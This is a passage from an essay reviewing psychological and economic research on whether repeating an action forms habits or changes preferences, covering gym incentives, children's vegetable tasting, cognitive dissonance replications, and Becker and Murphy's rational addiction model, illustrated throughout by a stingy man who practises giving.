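The number is less informative than it sounds. It measures how long people took to stop becoming more automatic, by their own report, rather than how long they took to have a habit at all. Lally and colleagues were reasonably confident only that a score below 21 meant there was no habit, and a person with the median values would pass 21 after about 18 days. People also levelled off at different scores, so someone with a low plateau could "finish" before someone who was already acting much more automatically. And since the study lasted 84 days, every result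 longer than that is an extrapolation.

The 66-day median also covers only 39 of the 96 volunteers. Fourteen had dropped out by day 60. The rest were excluded because their scores didn't rise, the curve fitted badly or not at all, or the plateau was too low to be a habit or impossibly high. The 39 typically performed their action on 88% of the days they reported on, compared with about 60% for people whose scores stayed flat or followed the curve poorly. So the median mostly describes people who kept going. They had also chosen something they wanted to do, whereas the stingy man has to repeat something he dislikes.

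Lally and colleagues also found that missing a single day did little to disrupt a new habit, although the psychologist William James had taught that people must not interrupt one. On the 140 occasions when someone missed a day after three days of success, the score fell by an average of 0.29 points, and once the person resumed, it usually went on rising at much the same rate. But an earlier study of exercise by Christopher Armitage found that people who missed a whole week were less likely to keep going.

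The shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues, in *The Shape of Habits*, point out that a curve with an extra constant will nearly always fit better than a straight line. They also propose trying an S-shaped curve, on which automaticity grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Zoltan Dienes, who edited the reviews of their plan, raised a more basic problem in *How much practice is needed* (2023). Scores on a scale with a maximum must eventually level off, whatever happens to the habit. Lally and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, and only seven cases reached the top of the scale. Still, 39 people are too few to estimate the median precisely, and de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned to repeat the study with 800 people in four countries.

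### Weeks for some habits and months for others

Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four of the studies reported how long a habit took to form:

| Study | Action | Reported time | How the time was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lally and colleagues | Eating, drinking or exercise | Median 66 days | Curve fitted to daily ratings |
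| Keller and colleagues | Healthy eating | Median 59 days | Time to a set level of habit |
| An earlier study by Lally's group | Healthy eating and self-weighing | Mean 91 days | Participants' own estimates |
| Fournier and colleagues | Stretching | Mean 106 days (morning) or 154 days (evening) | Curve fitted to daily ratings |

The medians are lower than the means, as one would expect if a few people take very long, but the actions and definitions also differ. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In Keller's study only 23% of the participants reached the required level, so the median of 59 days excludes the other 77%.

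Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias and five as having a low risk. Across the studies that measured habit strength before and after a programme, the pooled increase was 0.69 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much the programme contributed. Nearly all of these results are also self-reported, and people who have spent three months trying to form a habit may be inclined to report that they have one.

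Buyalskaya and colleagues used records of what people did instead of self-reports. A gym chain supplied more than 12 million check-ins, and a company that tracks hand hygiene with radio tags supplied more than 40 million records of hospital staff washing or not washing their hands. For each person, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the action from its context, which included the day of the week and the time since the last visit for the gym, and whether the person was entering or leaving a room and how often they had washed during their last shift for handwashing. A person should become easier to predict as a habit forms, so the researchers treated the habit as complete when predictability stopped rising.

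By this measure, gymgoers took an average of about six months to form the habit and hospital staff took a few weeks, according to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. The difference makes sense, because handwashing is quick and staff have many chances to do it each shift, while going to the gym takes planning and happens a few times a week. However, some staff may already have had the habit before the tags arrived, in which case the researchers were timing how long they took to settle back into it.

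A predictable person also may not be acting automatically. A woman who goes to the gym every Tuesday because that is when her sister can look after the children is predictable, but she may deliberate every week. The researchers had no data on automaticity, but they did check whether the more predictable gymgoers behaved like the overtrained rats. These gymgoers responded less when a programme offered rewards for going more often. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) describes this as consistent with the devaluation experiments. The support is indirect at best, because the programme raised the reward instead of removing it, and people with a fixed routine may have had little room for extra visits. The researchers report in the supplement that their direct field tests found no insensitivity to devaluation.

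### Do habits still serve a goal?

Psychologists disagree about what these findings imply about how habits relate to goals. Wendy Wood and colleagues, whose view Gardner and colleagues summarise, hold that a person forms a habit in pursuit of a goal, but that the situation can later prompt the action even if the goal has lost its value. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue instead that habitual behaviour remains goal-driven. Their view is compatible with the stingy man no longer deliberating, since the box might bring to mind the goal of helping the shelter so quickly that he gives without noticing it.

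Suppose a man who habitually puts a coin in a shelter's donation box learns that the shelter has closed and that someone is stealing the money. If his giving still depends on the goal of helping the shelter, he should stop once he has absorbed the news. If it depends only on seeing the box, he may catch himself reaching for a coin the next morning.

The results from overtrained rats support Wood's view, and the repeated failures to reproduce them in people give some support to Kruglanski and Szumowska. The popcorn study is harder to interpret. Eating stale popcorn may still have served some of the cinemagoers' goals, such as having something to do with their hands. But they would presumably have had those goals whichever hand they used, and they ate less of the stale popcorn with their non-dominant hand. This favours Wood, although using that hand may also have made them pay more attention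 to what they were eating.

Both kinds of process may exist. Wood and Neal suggested in 2007 that repeating a complex task may produce "goal-directed automaticity", which is fast and effortless but still flexible and tied to the original goal. Lally and colleagues concede that their questionnaire can't distinguish this from habit. A volunteer who ran before dinner "without thinking" might have stopped at once if a doctor had told her that running was bad for her. The 66-day figure is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes before an action no longer depends on its goal.

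People commonly blame habits when they fail to do what they want. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, note that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit and fewer than one in ten succeed each year. Nicotine dependence presumably explains much of this gap. Gardner and colleagues add that many real-world studies that seem to show habit overriding intention only compared a strong habit with a weak intention to do the same thing. Someone with little intention of spending money doesn't necessarily intend to save it. When habit and intention truly conflict, habit sometimes overrides intention in the laboratory, but observational studies often find no such effect.

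Gardner and colleagues conclude that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting change in behaviour. A person with a strong and stable intention can keep acting on it without a habit, as a man might visit his mother every week for years, deciding each time to go. A habit also may not be enough, because it supplies only one impulse among several, and some studies have found that gains in habit strength fade. Habits still help people do what they already intend to do. Among people who intend to use sunscreen, for instance, those with a strong habit are more likely to put it on.

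A habit in the psychologists' sense can therefore outlive the desire that started it, though the best evidence for this in people is still the popcorn study, and a determined person can often override the habit. The stingy man might give up on becoming generous in his second year and still find a coin in his hand as he passes the box, most likely when he is thinking about something else. If he notices and holds back, the theory of motivation that Gardner and colleagues use predicts that he will feel a growing urge to give, even though he no longer wants to become generous.

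## Does repetition change what people want, or only what they do?

If a stingy man practices giving, then gives up on becoming generous but still reaches for a coin automatically, repetition has changed what he does. It is harder to find out whether it has changed what he wants, because giving from habit can look the same as giving from desire.

Suppose a man regularly gives to a collection box on his way to work. If he told us that he likes giving more than he used to, that would help show that his preferences have changed, and not only his behavior. It would also help if he went to more trouble to give, say by walking ten minutes further when workmen close his usual street. The strongest evidence would be if he moved to a town with no collection box on his way to work and looked up the nearest shelter to give to. The old habit couldn't explain that, because the cue that used to prompt him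 would be missing.

Any of this evidence can mislead. People who have worked hard to like something may say they like it even if they don't. The man might walk the extra ten minutes because he still thinks giving improves his character. Going to great trouble to give may show that he values giving, but not that he enjoys it.

### Paying people to exercise

To learn what repetition does, researchers have to get people to repeat something they would not otherwise do. Charness and Gneezy paid students to go to the gym and then observed what they did after the payments stopped (*Incentives to Exercise*, 2009).

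In the first study, 120 students at the University of Chicago received a handout about the benefits of exercise. Forty didn't have to go to the campus gym. The other eighty got $25 for going at least once in the following week, and half of these could then earn another $100 by going eight more times in the next four weeks. The gym's swipe-card records showed how often each student went.

In the second study, at the University of California, San Diego, every student could earn $175 by coming to three sessions where researchers measured their weight, pulse and other health indicators. One group didn't have to visit the gym, one had to go once within a month, and one had to go eight times. All three groups earned the same amount, so extra income can't explain a difference between them.

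The table gives average visits per week before the scheme began and after it ended. The later period lasted seven weeks in Chicago and thirteen in San Diego.

| Required visits | Chicago, before | Chicago, after | San Diego, before | San Diego, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| One | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Eight | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.52 | 1.46 |

A single required visit made little difference. Students who had to go eight times went about twice as often afterwards as before in Chicago and nearly three times as often in San Diego, although attendance rose somewhat in all the San Diego groups. The increase showed no clear sign of fading by the end of the academic year, when the records stopped.

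All of the effect came from students who had been going to the gym less than once a week. Their average rose from 0.10 visits a week to 1.09 in Chicago and from 0.20 to 1.41 in San Diego, while students who already went regularly ended up going slightly less. Only half of the 76 irregular gymgoers who had to make eight visits in a month became regulars.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2017), in *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, tried a similar scheme on people who had just joined a private gym in the American Midwest. Of 836 new members, 690 took part. Three groups could earn a reward for going at least nine times in their first six weeks. One group was offered a $30 gift card, another a $60 gift card, and the third an item worth about $30 that each member had picked in advance. A control group got $30 however often they went. The rewards raised the share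 of people who reached nine visits from 48% to about 58%, but raised average attendance by only 0.14 visits a week. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in weeks 7 to 12, although Dan Acland and Matthew Levy had earlier found some lasting effect from a similar scheme.

This result is weaker evidence against lasting change than it looks. People offered a reward made, on average, less than one extra visit in six weeks, so they barely repeated the action more than people who weren't offered one. The experiment was also too small to detect a slight lasting effect.

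The control group may be more informative. Its members had paid to join, and new members expected to go three times a week on average. They went about nine times in their first six weeks, but by the end of the second month they had dropped from two visits a week to one. They had chosen to go and presumably wanted to enjoy it, but repetition did not keep them going at their initial rate. Still, one visit a week is not far below the rate at which Charness and Gneezy's students settled, so the two experiments may conflict less than they seem.

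### What kept the students going?

Suppose a student used to go to the gym once a month and now goes every Tuesday. Her swipe-card record would look the same whatever the reason for the change. She may have come to enjoy exercise. She may have formed a habit, so that she goes without much thought when her last Tuesday class ends. Or going may simply take less effort, because she knows how the machines work and no longer feels that everyone is looking at her. In that case, her preference between exercising and staying at home, awkwardness aside, may not have changed.

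Charness and Gneezy think initial barriers to going to the gym can't be the full explanation, since students in the one-visit groups had also gone once. But this argument addresses only barriers that a single visit removes. They list four common barriers to exercise: lack of time, embarrassment, being unable to exercise vigorously, and not enjoying it. Eight visits could lower the first three without changing how much students enjoyed exercise. In a footnote, they concede that they can't readily reject other explanations, though they think "habit formation" fits best.

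They use that phrase as economists do, for cases where having done something in the past makes a person want to do more of it now. This covers both new tastes and new routines. A habit in the psychologists' sense is less likely after eight visits, since gymgoers in the study by Buyalskaya and colleagues took about six months on average to form one. The likelier explanations are that people came to like going or that going became easier, and attendance data can't distinguish between the two.

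The researchers might have learned whether preferences had changed by asking the students at the end how much they enjoyed exercise, or by checking whether they joined a gym at home over the summer. A student who joined one would have done so without her old cue or her familiarity with the campus gym. She would still have been fitter than before, which makes exercise less unpleasant, so even this test would not have been perfect.

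### Learning to like vegetables

Food researchers do ask people what they like, but they mostly ask small children. *Eating for Pleasure or Profit* reports a trial in which children aged four to six repeatedly tasted a vegetable they disliked, and *Eating Veggies Is Fun!* describes the procedure. The children first rated six vegetables by choosing one of three faces, for "yummy", "just okay" and "yucky". The researchers then offered each child a small piece of the vegetable that child had ranked fourth, in 12 sessions over three weeks. Some children got a sticker for tasting it, some got praise and some got neither. All three groups came to like the vegetable more than a control group with no tastings did, and the gain was still there three months later.

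Parents can run the tastings themselves. *Increasing children's acceptance of vegetables* (2003) describes a trial that randomly assigned 156 parents to give their child a daily taste for two weeks, to receive information, or to do neither. The tastings raised liking and consumption. In a later trial, reported in *Parent-administered exposure to increase children's vegetable acceptance*, researchers posted instructions to families and found an odds ratio of about 12 for liking. That is a very large effect, but the parents who reported the results had also put effort into running the tastings.

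The average effect is much smaller. In *Repeated exposure and conditioning strategies for increasing vegetable liking and intake*, Appleton, Hemingway and colleagues (2018) pooled 17 comparisons with 820 participants. Repeated tasting raised liking by 0.35 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, and the effect was 0.30 at the longest follow-up, typically about six weeks later. Children also ate about ten grams more of the vegetable. All but five of the comparisons on liking were rated at high risk of bias. Researchers who compared the repeatedly tasted vegetable with another vegetable found no difference, but many of them had chosen a comparison vegetable that the children already liked.

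Appleton and colleagues also asked whether liking spreads to new foods, the closest parallel in these experiments to the stingy man looking for a shelter in a new town. At first, children who had been tasting other vegetables, usually several, liked a new one 0.38 standard deviations more than children with less experience or less variety did. The effect was no longer clear at the longest follow-up.

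Sometimes only behaviour changes. *To Taste or Not to Taste* summarises an experiment by Izumi and colleagues, who added certain fruits and vegetables to preschool menus twice a week for eight months. The children became more willing to try three of the nine foods, but they didn't like any of the vegetables more than children at another centre did. Perhaps this is because children don't always eat what they are served. Repeated tasting may also fail with very bitter foods. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* describes an experiment in which it worked for cauliflower but not for Brussels sprouts.

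One explanation for the successes is that children learn the food is safe. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure* says that children generally need eight to ten tastings, and that parents often give up earlier because they mistake a grimace for dislike. The stingy man could likewise mistake his reluctance in the first few weeks for a real dislike of giving. He might also learn that giving is safe, if a coin a day never leaves him short. But Appleton and colleagues counted only tastings without any bad association or consequence, so repeated giving may not have the same effect if each gift hurts.

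### Salt, nonsense words and boredom

Most of the vegetable research involved babies and young children, so it is a poor guide to adults. Some evidence suggests that adults' tastes shift too. In 1982 Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and Karl Engelman reported that young adults who kept to a low-sodium diet for five months came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers, while people on their usual diet did not. The groups were very small, and it is unclear whether the dieters' desires changed. They may have wanted the same salty taste as before but needed less salt to get it, because the same soup now tasted saltier to them.

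The psychologist Robert Zajonc made a more general claim in 1968, that people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly. He demonstrated this "mere-exposure effect" with nonsense words and photographs of faces, among other things. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments found a modest average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. The effect tended to be largest after 10 to 20 exposures. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues pooled later work with the earlier experiments and found that liking rises at first and then falls as exposures increase.

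These experiments give a reason to doubt that liking keeps growing for as long as a person keeps practising. But the people in them mostly saw trivial things for a few seconds at a time in a single session, which is not much like doing something once a day that helps somebody. The stingy man passes the box more than 200 times a year, but he would not necessarily get bored with giving in the first month or two, as he might with a nonsense word.

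### Do people come to believe in what they do?

Liking vegetables is very different from believing that strangers should have somewhere to sleep. Social psychologists have studied whether people who act as if they held an opinion come to hold it, which is closer to the second case. Two theories predict that they will.

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find inconsistent thoughts unpleasant. A man who believes it is better to keep his money, but knows he gives some to a shelter every morning, can relieve the discomfort by deciding that giving is worthwhile. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often work out their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would. On this account, the man doesn't need to feel any discomfort. He notices that he gives every day and concludes that he must care about the shelter.

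The usual test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which students write arguments for something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and tells the others to start. Students who had no choice can blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so on Festinger's theory, as later researchers developed it, they have less need to change their minds. Bem's theory also predicts this, because an onlooker learns little about people's opinions from what they do under orders. Earlier experiments usually found that the free group changed their opinions more, but often with only about 20 people in each group.

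Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants. Nearly all the laboratories asked two groups of students to spend up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees. One group was free to refuse, and the other was instructed to write. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other university policies. Everyone then rated their support for the proposal from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest).

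After exclusions, the main analysis included 3,822 people. Support for higher fees averaged 2.60 in the free group and 2.66 in the instructed group, so freedom to refuse made essentially no difference (−0.03 standard deviations), although the free group reported feeling freer. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, which was 0.26 standard deviations below the free group, so writing in favour of higher fees did raise support for them.

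*Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the researchers don't mention pilot testing their procedure. But they had tried out the essay topics in advance, and the difference in how free people felt suggests that the instructions worked. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers (2024) replies to critics by pointing to small samples and other weaknesses throughout the older research. Those weaknesses seem the more likely reason for the disagreement, since the 1983 experiment reported an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

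It is still unclear why writing the arguments had any effect. Students felt more uncomfortable and conflicted when they argued for higher fees, and Vaidis and colleagues take this to favour dissonance over self-perception. But among students who freely wrote those arguments, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to the fees, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something persuade themselves a little.

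If that is right, the result may not apply to the stingy man, because he doesn't think up arguments while he drops in his coin. He might gain more from explaining to a colleague why the shelter deserves the money. Joseph Butler warned that talking well about virtue can harden a person, and a study of five minutes of writing doesn't refute him. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the essay, so they don't know whether the change lasted even until the next day. The students also still strongly opposed higher fees.

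### Does a reward spoil the liking?

Paying people to repeat something might make them want it less, an effect economists call crowding out. Psychologists have worried about this since Edward Deci's 1971 experiments. Someone who exercises for pleasure and then gets paid for it may come to feel that she does it for the money, and stop when the payments end.

Charness and Gneezy's main result is weak evidence against crowding out, because most of it comes from students who had hardly been going to the gym, and people who never go can't go less. The regular gymgoers are a better test. In San Diego, regulars who had to go eight times made 0.20 fewer visits a week afterwards, while regulars in the other two groups made more. This may be a sign of crowding out, but the eight-visit group had only 11 people and the difference could easily be chance.

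*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* reports that the children who got stickers ate more of the vegetable than any other group and liked it as much as the other children who had tasted it. In one analysis by Appleton and colleagues, rewards appeared to raise liking by 0.70 standard deviations beyond repeated tasting alone. That number is probably too high, since three of the seven comparisons behind it set rewarded tasting against no planned tasting, and the results varied widely.

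*Facilitating or undermining?* (2011) suggests that the mixed results on food may depend partly on whether people already liked the food. This makes sense, because a reward can't reduce enjoyment that isn't there yet. So the volunteers' thanks can do little harm in January, when the stingy man hates giving. They might do some harm if he has begun to enjoy it by the autumn, though the children who were praised for tasting vegetables came to like them as much as those who got nothing.

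A reward can also get people to repeat an action for weeks without any lasting effect. Charness and Gneezy mention a lottery that got patients to take their medication more reliably, but when it ended, they went back almost exactly to their earlier rate. In several programmes that rewarded people for not smoking, participants also started again once the rewards stopped.

### What nobody has tested

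None of these experiments shows that repetition leads people to value an action for its own sake. To show that, a researcher would have to remove the other reasons for the action and see whether people still chose it. The stingy man would need a chance to make a gift that he believes will do nothing for his character, reputation or mood. If he went out of his way to make it anyway, that would be good evidence that he had come to care about the people in the shelter. We would still need to compare him with similar people who had not practised, to know that the practice caused the change.

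| Change after repetition | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with less deliberation | People's own ratings over weeks or months; devaluation tests in rats | Good that actions come to feel more automatic; weak that human habits outlast their goals |
| Enjoying the action more | Tasting trials pooled by Appleton and colleagues, with a rise of 0.35 standard deviations | Moderate for young children and vegetables; thin for adults and for anything like giving |
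| Valuing the action for its own sake | A shift of 0.26 standard deviations in opinion after writing arguments, from Vaidis and colleagues; continued gym attendance, which has other explanations | Weak and indirect |

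## Do people take into account that today's actions will change their tastes?

The stingy man started giving in order to change what he wants, so he expects that it will. Most people who take up smoking or jogging have no such plan, but they might still take into account that the more they do it, the more they will want to.

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that people take into account how today's actions will change their tastes. They use "addiction" for anything a person does more of because they have done it before. Their examples include religion, work and television as well as heroin. They use "rational" to mean only that people follow a consistent plan to get as much satisfaction as they can over time.

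### A stock that grows with use

In the model, a person's satisfaction at time $t$ is

$$u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]$$

Here $c$ is how much of the habit-forming activity the person does now, and $y$ is their consumption of everything else. $S$ is a stock that represents the lasting effects of past activity. Leaving out anything the person does to run the stock down on purpose, it changes at the rate

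$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c(t) - \delta S(t)$$

Each act adds to the stock, and a fixed fraction $\delta$ of it fades in each unit of time.

An act today affects later satisfaction, so its true cost can be higher or lower than its immediate cost. Becker and Murphy call this true cost the full price. The full price of a cigarette is what the smoker pays for it plus the money value of the later harm. If giving now makes a stingy man better off later, the full price of giving a pound is less than a pound.

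Past use makes present use more appealing if a larger stock increases the satisfaction from doing a little more now. But this alone doesn't guarantee that a person will do more. A heavy smoker may crave the next cigarette more than a light smoker does, and also have more to lose by smoking it. There is *adjacent complementarity* when the extra appeal outweighs the rise in the full price, so that doing more now leads to doing more later. Becker and Murphy derive this condition for it:

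$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

The term $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of present use, $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how quickly further additions to the stock become less valuable or more harmful, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The condition is easier to meet when $\sigma$ is high, so Becker and Murphy expect people who care little about the future to be more prone to harmful addictions.

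A person is in a steady state when new use replaces what fades, so that $c = \delta S$. Suppose something pushes the stock one unit above that level. An extra $\delta$ units will then fade each period. If the person responds to the larger stock by increasing their use by less than $\delta$, the stock drifts back and the steady state is stable. If they increase it by more than $\delta$, the stock keeps growing and the steady state is unstable.

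### A worked example

A rule of thumb with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It isn't the optimal plan in Becker and Murphy's model, because a man who follows it responds only to his past and never looks ahead. Let $S$ be the stingy man's stock this week and $c$ the number of coins he gives:

$$S_{\text{next}} = 0.8S + c, \qquad c = 0.25S - 0.5$$

If the formula for $c$ gives a negative number, he gives nothing. A fifth of the stock fades each week, but he gives an extra quarter of a coin for each extra unit of stock. At $S = 10$ he gives two coins, which replace the two units that fade, so the stock stays at 10. At any other level, the stock's distance from 10 grows by 5% a week as long as he keeps giving.

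| Week | Stock if he starts at 11 | Coins that week | Stock if he starts at 9 | Coins that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.25 | 9.0 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 2.66 | 7.3 | 1.34 |
| 40 | 17.0 | 3.76 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 21.5 | 4.87 | 0.4 | 0 |

Now suppose his stock is 9, and a friend persuades him to give two extra coins that week. His stock next week is 10.95 instead of 8.95, so his giving will grow even if the friend never asks again.

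With only one extra coin, he would reach 9.95 and eventually stop giving, but stopping would take about two years. After one year he would still be giving about 1.85 coins a week, so a researcher who followed him for that year might easily conclude that the push had worked permanently. Charness and Gneezy's attendance records cover much less than a year.

The size of the push can matter more than how long it lasts. If he starts with no stock and the friend gets him to give three coins a week, he passes the threshold of 10 after five weeks. At two coins a week, his stock approaches 10 but never reaches it. This is a little like Aristotle's advice to a stingy man to give more than feels right, although the result depends entirely on the numbers.

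Under this rule, a man who starts above 10 gives more and more without limit, which is absurd. Becker and Murphy avoid this by assuming that the pull of past use weakens as the stock grows, so use levels off at a second, stable steady state. People then tend to end up either abstaining or consuming a lot, which Becker and Murphy think is true of cigarettes and cocaine. They also use the threshold to explain how a temporary event, such as a stressful posting to Vietnam, can leave someone permanently addicted. But they acknowledge that most addicted veterans of that war quit drugs after coming home, so such lasting effects may be the exception.

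### Is this a change of taste at all?

Becker had already argued, with the economist George Stigler, that what looks like a change of taste usually isn't one. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they propose that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the man wants "music appreciation", which he produces from his time and his skill as a listener. As he builds up this skill, which they call *consumption capital*, he needs less time to produce the same amount of appreciation. He then consumes more of it, just as he might buy more apples if the price fell.

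In their account, heroin works the opposite way. Using it reduces the capital, so each dose produces less euphoria, and a user who is unwilling to go without euphoria takes more and more.

This fits some of what might happen to the stingy man. Perhaps he always liked feeling that he had helped someone, and after a year he has learned to picture where the money goes, so giving a coin now brings him more of that feeling, just as an hour of Mozart gives a practised listener more enjoyment than it gives a beginner.

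Stigler and Becker's theory fits badly if a man who gives to a shelter has come to care whether strangers have a bed for the night. A coin buys the shelter as much at the end of the year as at the start, so the price of helping a stranger hasn't fallen. If he now gives more on the same income, the obvious explanation is that he cares more about strangers. Stigler and Becker could say that he is really buying his own satisfaction, and that this has become cheaper. But then they would have to deny that he could ever give without expecting any satisfaction, and their theory gives no independent reason to deny that.

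In *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, Dabbs (2021) applies this approach to virtue, treating it as human capital and therefore as a tool rather than a taste. This is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's view that a just person chooses just acts for their own sake, since a tool is worth having for what it produces.

An article in Mises Daily, an online economics magazine, complains that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. In Becker and Murphy's version, though, it can be true both that the man's tastes stay the same and that they change. The function $u$ never changes, so his preferences among whole lives, each with its own history of giving, stay the same. But whether he ranks giving a coin above keeping it depends on $S$, which does change, so his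 preference in the ordinary sense has changed.

Becker and Murphy describe a smoker as one person with one plan, while several rival theories describe a person who wants to quit and a person who wants to smoke competing for control of the same body. Becker and Murphy insist that this difference is more than one of language, because their account predicts that someone who expects to do more of a habit-forming activity in the future should start doing more of it now, since doing so will make the activity easier or more rewarding later.

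### Washing hands before anyone is watching

Becker and Murphy argued that people look ahead by pointing out that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. This shows that many people respond to news about distant harm, but not that they foresee how smoking will change what they want.

Later economists tested whether people smoke less when cigarette prices are about to rise, and mostly reported that they do. But Auld and Grootendorst showed in 2004 that the usual statistical test also makes milk look rationally addictive. One reason is that prices in neighbouring years tend to move together. It is also doubtful that consumers knew future prices.

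In *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) avoided these problems with a handwashing experiment covering 2,943 households in 105 villages in rural West Bengal, India. Almost all the households had soap, but only 14% of the mothers said they used it before eating, and 57% of households explained without prompting that they didn't have the habit. The researchers gave some households a wall-mounted soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press.

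In some villages, the researchers told households that a lottery would decide whose sensor would be switched on to monitor their handwashing. Winners would receive a report every two weeks. About two weeks after handing out the dispensers, the researchers told one group of winners that monitoring would start on a date nearly eight weeks away. They circled the date on each family's calendar and wrote it on a sticker on the dispenser. The sensors were actually recording all along, so the researchers could see what these families did while the families believed no one was checking.

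Over the whole waiting period, the families who expected monitoring used the dispenser at dinnertime 5.2 percentage points more often than families who didn't expect it, an increase of 22.5%. In the last three weeks the difference rose to 8 points, or 39%. In the month after monitoring stopped, monitored households still washed 9.6 points more often than households that had only ever had a dispenser. So there was a lasting effect for the waiting families to foresee, and they seem to have prepared for it.

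In other villages, families earned a ticket for each evening they washed their hands, which they could exchange for household goods. Some learned in advance that the reward would triple, but they didn't wash any more than the others while they waited. Hussam and colleagues think this was because the families had little to prepare for. When the reward did triple, handwashing rose by only about 2 points on average, and the increase soon disappeared after the tickets stopped.

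The announcement of monitoring may simply have reminded people to wash. The ticket families had the same stickers and circled dates, which counts against this, but they were already earning rewards for washing, so a reminder may have had less effect on them. Some families may also have thought the monitoring had already begun. Hussam and colleagues consider this unlikely because they repeated the date at each visit and used a video with questions to check that people understood. Still, being monitored raised handwashing by 7 to 8 points, and expecting to be monitored in the final weeks had about as large an effect. This is surprising because the monitored families had a direct reason to wash as well as any reason to build a habit.

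In *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), the published version of the study, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues again conclude that people anticipate the habit. The later data are harder to explain with a habit stock that fades at a fixed rate. According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), families who had earned tickets eventually fell back to the level of those who had only a dispenser, but the next winter they washed nearly twice as often. A stock that has faded shouldn't come back by itself. In Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*, Hussam suggests that sniffling children may have prompted their parents to use the soap. This explanation is closer to the psychologists' idea of a habit, in which the link between cue and action can survive while the cue is absent.

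### Gym-goers who didn't see it coming

Acland and Levy, in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, asked people directly what they expected themselves to do. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they didn't exercise regularly at a gym, and could analyse data from 111. Much as Charness and Gneezy had, they offered about half of the participants $100 for going to the gym twice a week for four weeks, and 80% of this group did so.

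In the two months after the payments ended, the people offered $100 went 0.188 more times a week than the others, which roughly doubled the average. Hardly anyone went during the four-week winter break, and the effect largely disappeared afterward.

Acland and Levy asked people twice, just before the paid month and just after it, to predict how often they would go in the same later weeks. They also measured how much people valued coupons that would pay them for each visit, since a coupon is worth more to someone who expects to go often. Before the paid month, people predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they went on to make, and afterwards they still predicted two to four times as many. Acland and Levy attribute this to naivety about self-control, meaning that people expected to mind the immediate effort less in future than they did.

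We can't tell from that error whether people foresaw the habit, because the comparison group made it too. Acland and Levy looked at how the predictions changed over the month. The comparison group lowered its forecasts by about 0.42 visits a week, perhaps because the semester had turned out busier than expected. If the paid group had foreseen that a month of exercise would make them want to go more, they should have lowered theirs by the same amount. Instead, they hardly changed their forecasts for weeks without a coupon. They too had probably become more realistic about their time, but had also discovered a habit they hadn't expected.

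This is an example of *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In an earlier version of the study, which relied on strong assumptions, Acland and Levy estimated that the habit made each visit worth $2.60 more to people, who had predicted an increase of only $0.16, or about 6% of that.

The evidence is weaker than those figures make it look. The difference between the groups' forecasts was barely statistically significant, and it didn't appear for weeks in which people would hold a coupon. But the paid group didn't clearly go more often in those weeks either, so there may have been no habit to predict. Acland and Levy accept that they can't rule out other explanations, such as that some people knew exercise is habit-forming but doubted they would complete the eight visits, or that others made friends at the gym. They note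 that under any of these explanations, people still failed to predict how the month would affect them.

If people don't foresee that exercise will become a habit, they have less reason to start. Acland and Levy suggest this is why gyms don't sell programmes like the one they studied. Customers who expect to feel the same about exercise next month won't pay for help learning to like it.

### Phone users who knew but barely acted

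Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured both people's predictions and their behavior. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group learned that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period, starting three weeks later.

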